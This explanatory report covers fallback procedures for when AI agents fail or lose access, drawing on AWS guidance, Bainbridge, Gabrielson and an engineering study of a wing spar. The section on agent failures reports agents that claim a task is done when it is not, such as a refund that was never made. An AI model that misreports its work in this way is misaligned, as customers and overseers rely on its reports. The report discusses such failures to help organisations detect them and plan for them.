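# Fallback procedures for critical work done by AI agents

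## What a fallback is and why agent failures need one

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in several steps, reading files, calling other software and acting on the results. Organisations now give agents work that cannot stop for long, such as paying insurance claims, changing live software or running parts of an industrial plant. Agents sometimes fail, so these organisations need a fallback, which is a prepared way to finish a step, scale it back or stop it safely when the agent is unavailable or can't be trusted. A fallback may rely on a person, another model, or ordinary software that follows fixed rules.

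Suppose a travel insurer receives 400 claims a day. An agent reads each claim, with its receipts and medical letters, and proposes a payment. A claims handler accepts or rejects any proposal above £1,000, and ordinary software then sends the money. Assessing claims is an agent skill, a defined task that an agent can carry out, often packaged as a file of instructions and scripts. The handler's review is an approval point, where work waits until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. The head of claims is the step owner, the named person answerable for the assessment whether a person or an agent performs it. Most claims concern lost bags and late flights, but a few come from travellers in foreign hospitals that will not operate until the insurer promises to pay. Those few make the assessment a critical step, meaning that serious harm would follow if it were not done or were done wrongly.

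Suppose the agent goes down. The insurer's trigger for switching to the fallback is ten minutes without an answer. The claims then go to four handlers who can still assess them by hand, following a manual procedure called a runbook. Each handles 25 claims a day, so the fallback covers 100 of the 400 daily claims. Whether that is enough depends on the tolerable downtime, which is the longest interruption before the harm becomes unacceptable. That may be a week for a lost bag and an hour for an operation. If there are more urgent claims than four people can handle, or if nobody has ever tried the procedure, the insurer has a fallback gap, meaning a critical step whose fallback is missing, untested or too small.

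Packaging a task as an agent skill does not close such a gap. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for when it ends, and an interface through which other programs call it. The ending condition allows for a run that ends in failure, but whoever designs the workflow decides what happens to the work after that.

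### Four ways an agent fails

The agent may be unavailable, stop partway, or return wrong work that looks right, or the organisation may lose access to it. The main difference for planning is whether anyone notices the failure.

Unavailability is easy to detect because the program that calls the agent gets an error or no reply, and either can trigger the fallback. On 3 September 2026, Miller (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users* that all three services were down. The outages were obvious to customers, although none of the companies gave a clear cause, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026). Some Claude models kept working throughout, and nobody has established that the outages had a common origin.

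Withdrawn access is just as visible, but there is no fault to repair, so no engineer can say when the agent will be back. At 5:21pm on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, received a US government directive barring foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company complied by disabling both models for every customer, and left its other models running. PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) describes an earlier case, on a Friday in February, when the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

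Unlike a crashed program, an agent that stops partway often gives no sign that it has stopped. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes agents that leave a task incomplete without raising an exception, returning an error code or showing unusual delay. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used a public set of test runs on everyday apps such as email and shopping, and set aside 3,120 in which the agent had stopped mid-task without recording a status. The insurer would catch such cases only by checking for something missing, for instance by comparing the number of claims that come in each day with the number of decisions that go out.

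An agent's failures are hardest to catch when the work looks right. Advani mainly studies what he calls false success, as when an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone through but the database has no record of it. In 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, false success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks (about one airline conversation in ten) and 47% in retail tasks. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, it made up 3%. The gap is striking, but only telecom had such a check, and Advani wants evidence from more domains before anyone credits the check alone. The models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, also have successors now.

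AI judges, which read the transcript to decide whether the agent had finished the job, performed badly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, because they gave credit for confident closing language. A simple classifier trained on word counts reached 0.83.

Whether anyone notices an agent's failure therefore depends a good deal on the agent's surroundings. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software-engineering agents missed their own error when reasoning in 76% of cases, yet solved 72% of their tasks because failing tests exposed what they had missed. Agents operating ordinary computer programs usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. Insurance claims have no test suite, so unless the insurer builds its own check, the first sign of a wrong payment may be a complaint.

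### What can take over

The table sets out the usual fallbacks, starting with those that disturb normal work least.

| Fallback | Failures it can cover | Failures it cannot cover |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A brief outage; a run that stopped partway, if repeating it does no harm | A long outage; withdrawn access; a mistake the agent will make again |
| Another model | One supplier's outage; withdrawn access to one model | An outage that hits both suppliers; a mistake both models make |
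| Ordinary software | All four kinds, for cases that fit fixed rules | Any case that needs judgement |
| A person | All four kinds, at the pace staff can keep up | Volume beyond that pace; work nobody has practised |
| Reduced service | Loss of the agent, for the most urgent cases | The cases left waiting |
| Safe stop | Any failure, where the work can wait without harm | Steps where delay is itself the harm |

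Every row assumes that somebody has noticed the failure. If nobody has, no trigger fires and the best fallback in the world sits idle.

Retrying can do harm. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, argues from his work as an Amazon engineer that overload often triggers retries, and that the extra requests then make the overload worse. A request that seems lost may also have gone through, so a retry can repeat work the server has already done. Rutgers University's *Engineering distributed systems* lists this among the ordinary hazards of computing across several machines. At the insurer, it means paying a claimant twice unless the payment software can recognise a repeat.

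Switching to another model is the natural response to withdrawn access, and the US agencies did this. The departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services stopped using Claude on the Monday after the order, and agencies moved to rivals such as OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). But staff who have used one model for months know which of its outputs need a second look, and a quick switch loses that advantage. A researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made new ones.

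Ordinary software handles fewer kinds of cases, but it handles them predictably. It could pay a flat sum for any flight that the airline's records show as six hours late, without using a model, but it could not interpret a surgeon's letter. A reduced service would send the hospital cases to the four handlers and tell everyone else to expect a delay. A safe stop would hold all claims in the queue. For lost bags, this is a safe state (a condition in which a system can wait without causing harm), but the delay would be dangerous for a patient awaiting surgery.

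### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

New mistakes are one worry. The other is that the replacement makes the same ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the arithmetic for a model that checks another's work, and it applies equally to a model that replaces another. Let a be the chance that the first model gets a given case wrong, and b the chance that the second one does. If their errors are independent on each single case, then across all cases:

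P(both wrong) = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance measures how much the two models tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose one claim in ten includes a handwritten foreign invoice, each model misreads a random half of these, and neither makes any other error. Each model is then wrong on 5% of claims. Multiplying the two rates predicts that both will be wrong on 0.25% of claims, but both are actually wrong on a quarter of the handwritten ones, or 2.5% of all claims, which is ten times as many. If the second model serves as the fallback, it gets half of the first model's failures wrong, even though its overall error rate is only 5%.

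Ghanem attributes such overlap to models from different companies being trained on much the same public text. A different vendor is therefore weak evidence of independence, so it is sensible to test for independence by giving the second model the cases that the first got wrong.

Measurements of this kind mostly support his view. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write the same program using different models and programming languages, then ran the 48 acceptable versions on a million inputs. On 429 of them, two or more versions failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures traced back to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found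 that all of them missed the same 17 (5.2%), about twice what the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but no method of choosing among those models' answers could have got those 17 right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that erred on a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

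A second model can still be useful. When Ron and colleagues let three versions vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that, on all ten benchmarks, groups of models chosen for their diversity gave 0.2 to 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than equally capable groups. But these gains came from several models answering every question together, whereas a fallback model is called in only after the first has failed.

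Some faults also lie outside the model. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports an audit of a collection of scientific tools that agents can call. The audit found 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but returned incomplete data or functions, without notifying the agent or the user. A replacement model that called the same tool would get the same incomplete results.

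### Why oversight is not a fallback

Approving an agent's proposals is a different job from doing the agent's work when it fails, so the insurer's handler at the approval point is not necessarily a fallback. The handler can see that £40,000 is too much for a lost suitcase and reject it without being able to say what the policy does owe. When the agent is down, there is no proposal to reject, and the handler has to work out the payment from the receipts. A retired assessor who could do that calculation would make a good fallback, but she would provide no oversight because nobody shows her the agent's work.

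Review has limits even as oversight. Ghanem notes that a reviewer who reads the machine's conclusion before forming a view is no longer independent of it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that if an organisation automates a decision because human judgement is not good enough, it cannot sensibly ask a human to judge whether each decision is right. It can expect at most an opinion on whether the result seems acceptable.

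### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation makes people worse at both tasks. They cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators who only watch also stop practising, so their physical skills deteriorate. Their knowledge of the process becomes harder to recall, and newcomers may never develop it, because people learn the process by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

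The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, so the job demands more skill than usual from someone who now has less. The operator doesn't know the current state of the plant either. Manual operators, she noted, would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Written procedures help, but they can't cover every event, so the operator has to fill in the gaps. She concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the greatest spending on human training.

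She proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She also wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". An agent that reports a refund that never happened does not meet that standard.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that relies mainly on argument, with a few supporting studies, and its clearest evidence concerns manual control. Assessing a claim is closer to what Bainbridge called cognitive skill. Later researchers have tried to measure how quickly this kind of skill starts to decay in pilots and doctors. But decay needs little more than a lack of practice to begin, and the handlers get no practice if the agent assesses all 400 claims.

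### The case against a manual path for every step

Keeping a fallback ready costs money. To match the agent's 400 claims a day, the insurer would need sixteen handlers instead of four, and most days the extra twelve would have nothing urgent to do. Keeping handlers in practice adds to the cost, because it means giving them claims the agent could have done.

The manual path may also work worse than the system it replaces. The engineer Jacob Gabrielson makes this case in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, written in 2019 for Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS. When an airport's display boards fail, staff write the flights on whiteboards, which are hard to read and keep current, and prone to error. Gabrielson accepts that an airport needs the whiteboards, but he thinks fallbacks in software are almost never worth having because they are hard to test, run so rarely that their bugs stay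 hidden for years, and start up when everything else is already in trouble. He uses "fallback" more narrowly, to mean a different mechanism that achieves the same result, and does not count retries or spare copies.

His main example dates from around 2001. Amazon's website showed delivery times from a cache, a fast local copy of the data. If the cache failed, the web servers queried the main database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and the warehouses stopped too because they used the same database. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing delivery times.

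Four handlers who suddenly receive 400 claims are in much the same position as that database. Gabrielson prefers to spend the money on making the main system more reliable, but the insurer largely can't do this because it rents its model, whereas Amazon owned its database. No engineering by the insurer would have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June.

Gabrielson and Bainbridge agree that a fallback nobody uses cannot be relied on. Gabrielson advises running an essential fallback in production as often as possible. For a human fallback, the equivalent is to have staff do a share of the daily work without the agent, or practise doing so in regular drills. Few organisations can do this for every step, which is a reason to keep manual paths only for critical steps that cannot be down for long and to let the rest wait. The insurer, for example, might have its handlers process a few hospital cases each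 day without the agent, but no lost-bag claims.

Some steps cannot rely on a person as the fallback. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, and some failures unfold within seconds, too fast for anyone to diagnose. She wrote that such failures need a reliable automatic response, and that if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

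## Amazon Web Services' written procedure for working without agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the source of Gabrielson's warning against fallbacks in software, now tells customers who run agents to keep a manual fallback. The advice appears in *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, one of 150 recommended practices in AWS's Agentic AI Lens. AWS's *Appendix A* lists them all. "Break-glass" refers to the panel over a fire alarm, which people break only in an emergency. The practice aims to ensure that a complete agent failure leads to a short period of manual work instead of a long outage.

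AWS sells the computing that agents run on, and many of the practices recommend AWS products. AWS credits its own architects and technical writers as contributors. The *Conclusion* describes the practices as the collective experience of teams that have run agents, but gives no trial results. AWS rates the risk of having no break-glass procedure as high, but 90 of the 150 practices get that rating. Still, a manual procedure needs no AWS product, and most of the advice is ordinary continuity planning.

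### The six steps

An organisation first lists every critical process that depends on an agent and works out what would happen if the agent were unavailable. It then ranks the processes, from those where an outage would stop a service to those where it would be a brief inconvenience, and writes procedures for the top ones first. AWS gives no scoring method, but the travel insurer could sensibly rank processes by how soon an outage would cause harm, putting hospital cases (an hour) above lost bags (a week). This ranking only covers an agent that has stopped. An agent that made wrong payments on lost-bag claims for a week could cost the insurer a lot of money, so the insurer should rank the harm from wrong work separately.

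The manual procedure comes next, and it has to assume that no agent is working. AWS names six things it should contain. The right-hand column shows what the insurer might write.

| Content | Example for hospital claims |
|---|---|
| Trigger | No answer from the agent for ten minutes |
| Step-by-step instructions | Read the medical letter, check the policy limit, work out the payment, enter it in the payment software |
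| Access credentials | Emergency accounts that let the four handlers enter payments |
| Contacts | The head of claims, with a named deputy as backup |
| Expected completion time | 19 minutes per claim |
| Criteria for returning to the agent | The agent's decisions match the handlers' on recent claims |

AWS separately recommends giving agents and people different permissions. This is good security, but a handler may then lack the credentials to enter a payment that the agent normally enters, a problem that is easy to overlook.

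The expected completion time determines how early the trigger must fire. Each handler assesses 25 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 19 minutes. Suppose five hospital cases arrive just as the agent fails, and the four handlers need ten minutes to log in. The fifth case has to wait for a free handler, so clearing all five takes 38 minutes of work. With a ten-minute trigger, the insurer finishes the fifth case 58 minutes after it arrived, just inside the one-hour limit. With a 15-minute trigger, it would finish about three minutes too late. In general:

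latest trigger = tolerable downtime − time to assemble staff − time to clear the urgent cases

The third step is to name main and backup contacts and keep their details current. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* cites the familiar problem of contact lists that name people who have moved on. AWS also warns against procedures that only one or two people can carry out, and recommends cross-training and instructions that don't assume expertise. Such instructions work for entering a payment, but they won't teach a newcomer to interpret a surgeon's letter during an outage.

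AWS considers keeping the procedure in the wrong place the most common and most dangerous mistake. If the instructions are in an internal wiki that depends on the same infrastructure as the agent, staff lose both when that infrastructure fails. AWS recommends a separate, highly available location, with offline copies for whoever is on call. Gabrielson describes how AWS takes a similar precaution in software by sending login credentials in advance to the servers it rents out. The credentials stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if the system that distributes them fails. The insurer should also check for less obvious dependencies. For example, if only the agent sorts incoming receipts into claim files, handlers who have the instructions will still lack the receipts they need when the agent fails.

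The fifth step sets the triggers for switching to work without agents. AWS gives two examples: an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, and the agent infrastructure being completely unavailable for five minutes. With fixed conditions, staff don't have to debate under pressure whether things are bad enough to switch. AWS also wants the automatic alert to include which condition has been met.

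Finally, staff rehearse the procedure. Every quarter they walk through it without carrying it out, which exposes outdated references and missing steps. Twice a year they hold a full drill, doing the work by hand in a copy of the system that serves no customers. They then revise the procedure based on what they learned.

Full drills can still miss problems, although AWS says they catch everything the walk-throughs miss. Gabrielson points out that simulating a cache failure would not have revealed the flaw behind Amazon's outage of about 2001, which appeared only when many caches failed together. Likewise, four handlers working through a dozen test claims would not find out what happens when 400 real ones arrive. Many organisations may not even run full drills. AWS's five-level maturity scale places walk-throughs at level three and full drills at level four, so a company can reach level three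 without anyone having done the agent's work by hand.

### What the software tries first

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* warns that relying on manual recovery alone scales poorly and can turn routine problems into incidents. Software therefore handles common failures, and people take over when it has no options left.

The simplest response to a failure is to retry. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends this when a model is overloaded or briefly unavailable, but not when a login is refused, because the same request would fail again. An order like the June directive would presumably look to the software like a refused request, so the software should go straight to a fallback.

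Delays between retries should grow. In the usual scheme, the maximum delay doubles each time, from 1 second to 2, 4 and then 8. The software picks a random delay up to that maximum. The randomness, which engineers call jitter, stops thousands of programs from retrying at the same instant. AWS also limits retries within each run and across all runs. Without the shared limit, 100 runs with three retries each could send 400 requests to a service that was already failing to answer 100.

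If failures continue, an automatic cut-off called a circuit breaker stops the agent from calling the service. The example settings in AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* block calls when half of those in a 60-second window fail, or when five in a row time out. After 30 seconds, the software checks whether the service has recovered. These settings suit a busy service, though AWS says that thresholds should depend on the service. The insurer receives a claim every 72 seconds, so if it counted whole claims, most windows would contain one claim or none, and a single failure would count as a 100% error rate.

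When the main model is cut off, the software can send work to a substitute. AWS's example is a switch from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3 Haiku, both old Anthropic models. This fallback could have kept working under the June directive, but not under the February order against all of Anthropic's technology. When a tool fails, AWS recommends trying an equivalent tool, then offering a reduced service, then handing the work to a person. It also tells teams to warn users whenever quality drops.

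People should take over once the retries are used up and no acceptable substitute remains. On AWS's example figures, a total outage would activate the cut-off within about a minute, and about eight probes would fail before the five-minute trigger alerted staff. If a step cannot tolerate five minutes of downtime, software has to bring it to a safe state without waiting for staff.

The handover goes better if the software has saved its progress. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP01 Design workflows in stages with incremental recovery* recommends dividing work into stages, then saving and checking each stage's output before starting the next. This is meant to let software resume from the last completed stage, but a handler could also use the records to see which claims the agent had finished.

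### A proposed design that checks the substitute

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a more formal version of this sequence, in which a layer of software would manage agents from different suppliers. When a supplier becomes too slow or unhealthy, the layer looks for another that can do the same task. Before switching, it checks that current policy allows the replacement to do the work and see the data. The replacement gets only the time, money and attempts that remain, and a verifier compares its result with the success criteria. If every option fails, the layer passes the work to a person or ends it.

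Both checks would help the insurer. A substitute model hosted abroad may not be allowed to read customers' medical letters, and it is better to find that out before sending them. Checking the result could also catch a substitute that answers promptly but gets the payment wrong. Limiting the substitute to the remaining time would help too, because otherwise each new attempt would get the full time limit again and the patient would wait longer.

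The design gives little detail, though, on how a person takes over. In the "escalated" state, work pauses until a person decides whether it may continue, which is closer to an approval point than to a fallback. Sharma and Shah do count people among the possible providers of a task, and they treat staff availability and workload as things to schedule, so the insurer could register its handlers as the last substitute. But they do not explain how to keep people ready to do the work. The design is also a draft, and they have not tested it at scale.

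### Errors that no trigger catches

The triggers AWS gives as examples work when an agent has visibly broken down. Suppose the insurer's agent answers every claim promptly but gets 5% of them wrong in plausible ways, such as by missing an exclusion in the policy. That makes 20 wrong decisions a day. A counter of failed requests would show an error rate of 0%, because every request succeeded.

The 50% trigger would fail even if the counter could recognise every wrong decision. About 12 claims arrive in 15 minutes, so the agent would have to decide at least seven of them wrongly to set off the alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is about one in two million. With 32 such periods a day, the insurer would wait roughly 170 years for an alarm. Lowering the threshold to 5% would cause frequent false alarms, because one wrong decision in 12 is 8%. An agent with a tolerable error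 rate of 1% would set off the alarm about once in every nine periods, or three or four times a day.

What would catch these errors is a person reassessing a random sample of finished claims. The chance of finding at least one wrong claim in a sample of n is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 59 claims, it reaches 95%. But one wrong claim proves little, since no process is perfect. If the insurer accepts an error rate of 1% and wants to know whether it has risen to 5%, it could check 200 claims and raise the alarm if it finds six or more errors. This would produce a false alarm about 2% of the time and catch the rise about 94% of the time.

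Checking a sample of 200 claims takes four weeks at ten a day, which uses 40% of one handler's working day, and in that time the agent gets about 400 claims wrong. At 40 a day, the check takes one week and the agent gets about 100 wrong, but the work needs 1.6 handlers. A random sample would include very few hospital cases, so the insurer should check all of those. When the alarm sounds, somebody has to switch the work to the handlers and find the wrong payments that have already gone out.

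Ordinary software can run a narrower check on every claim by comparing the payments the agent reports with the payment records. This would expose an invented refund, like the one in Advani's study, the same day, but it would miss a real payment of the wrong amount.

AWS recognises the problem in other parts of the Lens. *AGENTOPS05-BP04 Define and track KPIs for agent workflows* notes that measures such as processor use show whether an agent is running but not whether it is working. AWS recommends recording normal performance for two to four weeks as a baseline, then using software that flags unusual changes and updates the baseline over time. This could catch a sudden decline, but if the agent has been wrong 5% of the time since its first day, the baseline will include that error rate. Updating the baseline might also hide a slow decline. In another practice, AWS suggests comparing the agent's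 behaviour with answers prepared by human experts, which would give the insurer the fixed standard it needs.

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* also recommends sampling live work, but mostly uses AI judges to score it. It suggests scoring each sample with several prompts and combining the scores, with periodic human review to catch what the judges miss. Advani's poor results with AI judges are a reason to rely more on the human review. Sharma and Shah warn that combining scores may not help if all the prompts go to the same model with the same context.

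Handlers should do this review from the receipts, without seeing the agent's answer, so that they follow the manual procedure on real claims every day. This resembles Gabrielson's alternative to a fallback, in which teams run both methods side by side in production and treat both as valid sources. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, part of its general reliability guidance, still refers readers to his article. Ten blind reassessments a day would come much closer to his standard than two drills a year on a test system.

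### Going back to the agent

AWS asks for criteria for returning work to the agent but gives no examples. The cut-off's probe is too weak a test for this, because one successful call shows only that the agent answers. A recovering service may also fail again within minutes, making staff switch back and forth. Sharma and Shah recommend hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for returning to the agent than for leaving it. The insurer might switch to its handlers when the error rate stays above 50% for 15 minutes, and return to the agent only after the rate has stayed below 5% for an hour.

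The insurer also needs to check whether the agent's decisions are right, which matters most if the service comes back with a different model. After a one-day outage, the insurer has 100 claims that its handlers assessed by hand. It can run the agent on those claims with payments switched off and compare the decisions. If all 100 match, and the handlers were right, the insurer can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate on such claims is below 3%. It would learn little about hospital cases, which are rare, so handlers should keep assessing those by hand for longer.

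The procedure also needs a rule for clearing the backlog. One day without the agent leaves 300 claims waiting, and sending them all through at once would overwhelm the handler who approves them. Some claims may be half finished, or a handler may have already paid them. AWS recommends making tasks idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. The insurer could do this by giving each claim a unique payment number that the payment software accepts only once.

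### How many organisations do this

AWS gives no figures on how many customers have written these procedures or held the drills. The nearest surveys measured other things, and companies that sell recovery products paid for some of them. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports a survey of 804 senior decision-makers at large companies that run agents. Only 30% had robust, fully tested ways to undo an agent's actions, and 43% said their recovery processes did not cover all agents or incident types. A company that can undo a wrong payment may still be unable to work out the right one by hand. Rubrik, which supported the survey, sells software for undoing agents' mistakes.

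ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and risk, polled 681 people from those fields in Europe in February 2026. Of these, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident, and 21% thought it could do so within half an hour. Not knowing this is poor preparation for a manual takeover, which often begins with stopping the agent.

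Claims of readiness deserve some suspicion. *Keepit survey finds gap in AI disaster recovery plans* (Knowles, 2026) reports that 94% of the 301 IT decision-makers surveyed by the backup company Keepit were confident that their recovery plans covered agents. Yet CIR Magazine's *Poll points to gap between AI adoption and recovery planning* reports that 52% in the same survey had doubts about this. Keepit puts the average self-rated readiness at 3.16 out of 5.

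The company incident.io, which sells incident-management software, advertised an October webinar called *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?* The advertisement said that most engineering teams had not treated AI models as a dependency, and that failures showed up as incidents "nobody has a runbook for", but it gave no numbers. None of the figures cited here shows how many organisations have had staff do an agent's work by hand, even in a drill. If only 30% of large companies have fully tested a way to undo what their agents do, probably even fewer have rehearsed working without them, though this is a guess.

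## An engineering study that gives every step a role, a check and a fallback

AWS tells customers to start from a list of critical processes, but a process such as paying claims contains many steps, and each may need a different fallback. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), Puxue Tan, an engineer at Queen's University Belfast, proposes a formal record for each step in which AI might take part, and tries it out on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing.

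Before an engineer uses a wing part drawn by an AI-written program, somebody has to state what requirements the part must meet, how to check it, what counts as acceptance, and what to do if the evidence is insufficient. Tan objects to the cautious approach of having a person review everything, because it leaves no record of what the reviewer checked or against which standard. Software can check some work better than a person can, and some work should not involve AI at all.

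Tan therefore divides a workflow into units small enough that one way of using and checking AI suits the whole unit, and assigns each one of six arrangements, called regimes. The examples in the table are for the travel insurer.

| Regime | Who produces and releases the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check (Type A) | AI produces it; software releases it only if it passes fixed tests | An agent drafts the handlers' rota, and software checks that every shift is covered |
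| Statistical check (Type B) | AI produces it; software releases it if it scores above a threshold set from past cases | An agent assesses lost-bag claims, and only high-scoring ones skip review |
| Human acceptance (Type C, "adjudicate") | AI drafts it; an authorised person accepts, revises or rejects it | An agent proposes a payment above £1,000, and a handler decides |
| AI advice (Type C, "assist") | An authorised person produces it, using AI material labelled as advice | An agent summarises a surgeon's letter, and a handler works out the payment |
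| Existing software (Type D) | An established conventional program produces it | The payment software sends the money |
| No AI (Type E) | People usually do it, without AI | A handler phones the hospital |

Tan doesn't rank the regimes because they provide different guarantees. If the checking software is sound, an automatic check guarantees that every released item meets the written tests. A statistical check only limits the share of released items that are wrong. Human acceptance guarantees only that an authorised person approved the item, not that they were right to approve it.

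Statistical checks need a lot of evidence. In the simplest case, the number of released items that trusted reviewers must find free of error, for 95% confidence, is about:

3 ÷ the tolerated error rate

For a 1% error rate, that means 299 items in a row, and for 0.1% it means 2,995. The insurer could collect 299 items within days, but a one-off wing design has no such population of cases. The result also holds for only one version of the model, so a substitute model used during an outage would have no valid statistical check, even if the insurer had carefully calibrated one for the original model.

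### The rule that assigns a regime

The engineer works down a list and stops at the first line that applies:

1. Established software already does the job, and AI would add nothing worthwhile: keep the software.
2. AI can't usefully contribute, or the organisation doesn't permit it: use no AI.
3. AI may help, but its output may not serve as the finished work: use AI for advice only.
4. An approved written test exists, and software can reliably apply it: use the automatic check.
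5. An approved written test exists, along with a properly calibrated statistical check: use the statistical check.
6. None of these applies: have an authorised person accept or reject the AI's work.

If the insurer already has software that pays a flat sum for late flights, those claims stop at the first line. Lines 4 and 5 require a check that exists today. If someone could write a check but hasn't, the unit moves down to human acceptance, and the engineer records the better regime as a target.

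Every unit gets exactly one regime, though Tan concedes that this follows from how the list is built and is not a discovery about engineering. People still have to judge what is worthwhile and what to permit, and two engineers may divide the same workflow differently. The list also doesn't directly cover how much harm a failure would cause or how long the step can wait. Lost-bag claims and hospital claims could therefore fall under the same regime but need very different fallbacks.

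### When a record counts as ready

The record for each unit has seven fields: the requirement, the approved written test (if there is one), the regime, the mechanism that produces or releases the work, the fallback (where one applies), the conditions that must hold, and what the regime guarantees. Each condition needs evidence, which may be a mathematical proof, data, an authorised decision or engineering evidence such as testing. The record is READY if every condition has adequate evidence. Otherwise it is NOT READY, and the organisation carries on with its existing process without AI, which assumes it still has one.

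Tan defines the fallback as the path that work takes when the AI's output is not accepted. The AI may try again, a person may do the work, or someone senior may decide. The definition allows a fallback that produces nothing, and Tan notes that separate evidence is needed to show that a fallback is available and good. An automatic check must have a declared fallback to be READY, but the fallback need not have been tried.

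How good the fallback is turns out to matter a great deal for whether AI improves the work at all. Tan shows that, on recurring work:

gain in accuracy = share of work released × (old error rate on that work − error rate of the released AI work)

This holds only if the fallback handles the rejected cases as accurately as the old process would have. Suppose the insurer's check releases 360 of the 400 daily claims, with 2% of them wrong, and sends the 40 harder ones to handlers. Before the insurer used the agent, handlers got 3% of the 360 wrong and 5% of the 40, or about 13 claims a day. With the agent, the total falls to about nine if the handlers are as accurate as before. If they are out of practice and get 20% of the hard claims wrong, the total rises to about 15, which is more than without the agent.

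### Seventeen units and one wing spar

Tan used a computer model to check whether a 2.4-metre aluminium segment of a wing spar, a beam that runs along the wing, would be overstressed or buckle when fixed at one end and loaded at the other. The work had 17 units: one with an automatic check, six with existing software, four with human acceptance and six with AI advice. Before the run, Tan fixed the criteria, tools and acceptance rules, and all 17 records were marked READY. Three of the units show how differently steps can be arranged.

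**Specifying the geometry.** AI suggested the starting dimensions and Tan adopted them, so the regime is human acceptance. If the suggestions had been unsuitable, the fallback was for Tan to specify the geometry again. But the person who takes over has already seen the AI's numbers and may stay close to them, so Tan does not presume, under human acceptance, that the fallback performs as well as the old process did.

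Claude Opus 5.5 took 39.7 seconds to write the design program, which draws the spar, without access to the checking software or the reference program that Tan had adopted. The checking software then ran the program, measured the resulting shape and either accepted or rejected it. In tests before the study, this software had rejected all 15 deliberately faulty shapes, including one with a hole a millimetre out of place. The model could make up to three attempts, with a list of failed checks after each rejection. If all three failed, an engineer would write the program, which had to pass the same checks. If the engineer's program also failed, the work would stop.

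Tan judged whether the analysis was adequate. AI compiled evidence and proposed findings, so the regime for this step is AI advice. The listed fallback is "Report limitation", which means telling readers that the question remains open. The study came close to using it. A simple calculation and a fuller one agreed within the 5% limit, but Tan had ruled beforehand that agreement would not count as a pass, because nobody had shown that the model of the loaded end stayed valid when that end rotated.

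The other units had weaker fallbacks. The six that used existing software would have stopped, which is safe for a research study but not for a hospital claim. Four units were marked READY with no fallback listed. Those four, and the other six units with human acceptance or AI advice, depended on Tan's judgement. The records list no deputy, so if Tan had fallen ill, nobody would have been available to do ten of the 17 units.

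The design program passed all 23 checks at the first attempt, so the run never used that fallback. The study therefore did not test how long an engineer would have needed to write the program, or whether the engineer's version would have passed. One success is also weak evidence of how often the model succeeds.

READY did not guarantee a good result either. Twelve units passed, three ended with a question for engineering judgement, and the label did not apply to two. The problem was the stress figures. Engineers calculate stress by dividing a shape into small elements, and the result should settle as the elements get smaller. In the flange, the flat edge of the beam, the stress was 246.5 megapascals, just over half the limit of 469. But it had risen from 182.6 on the previous, coarser grid, a change of 26% when the rule allowed 5%, so the software withheld a pass.

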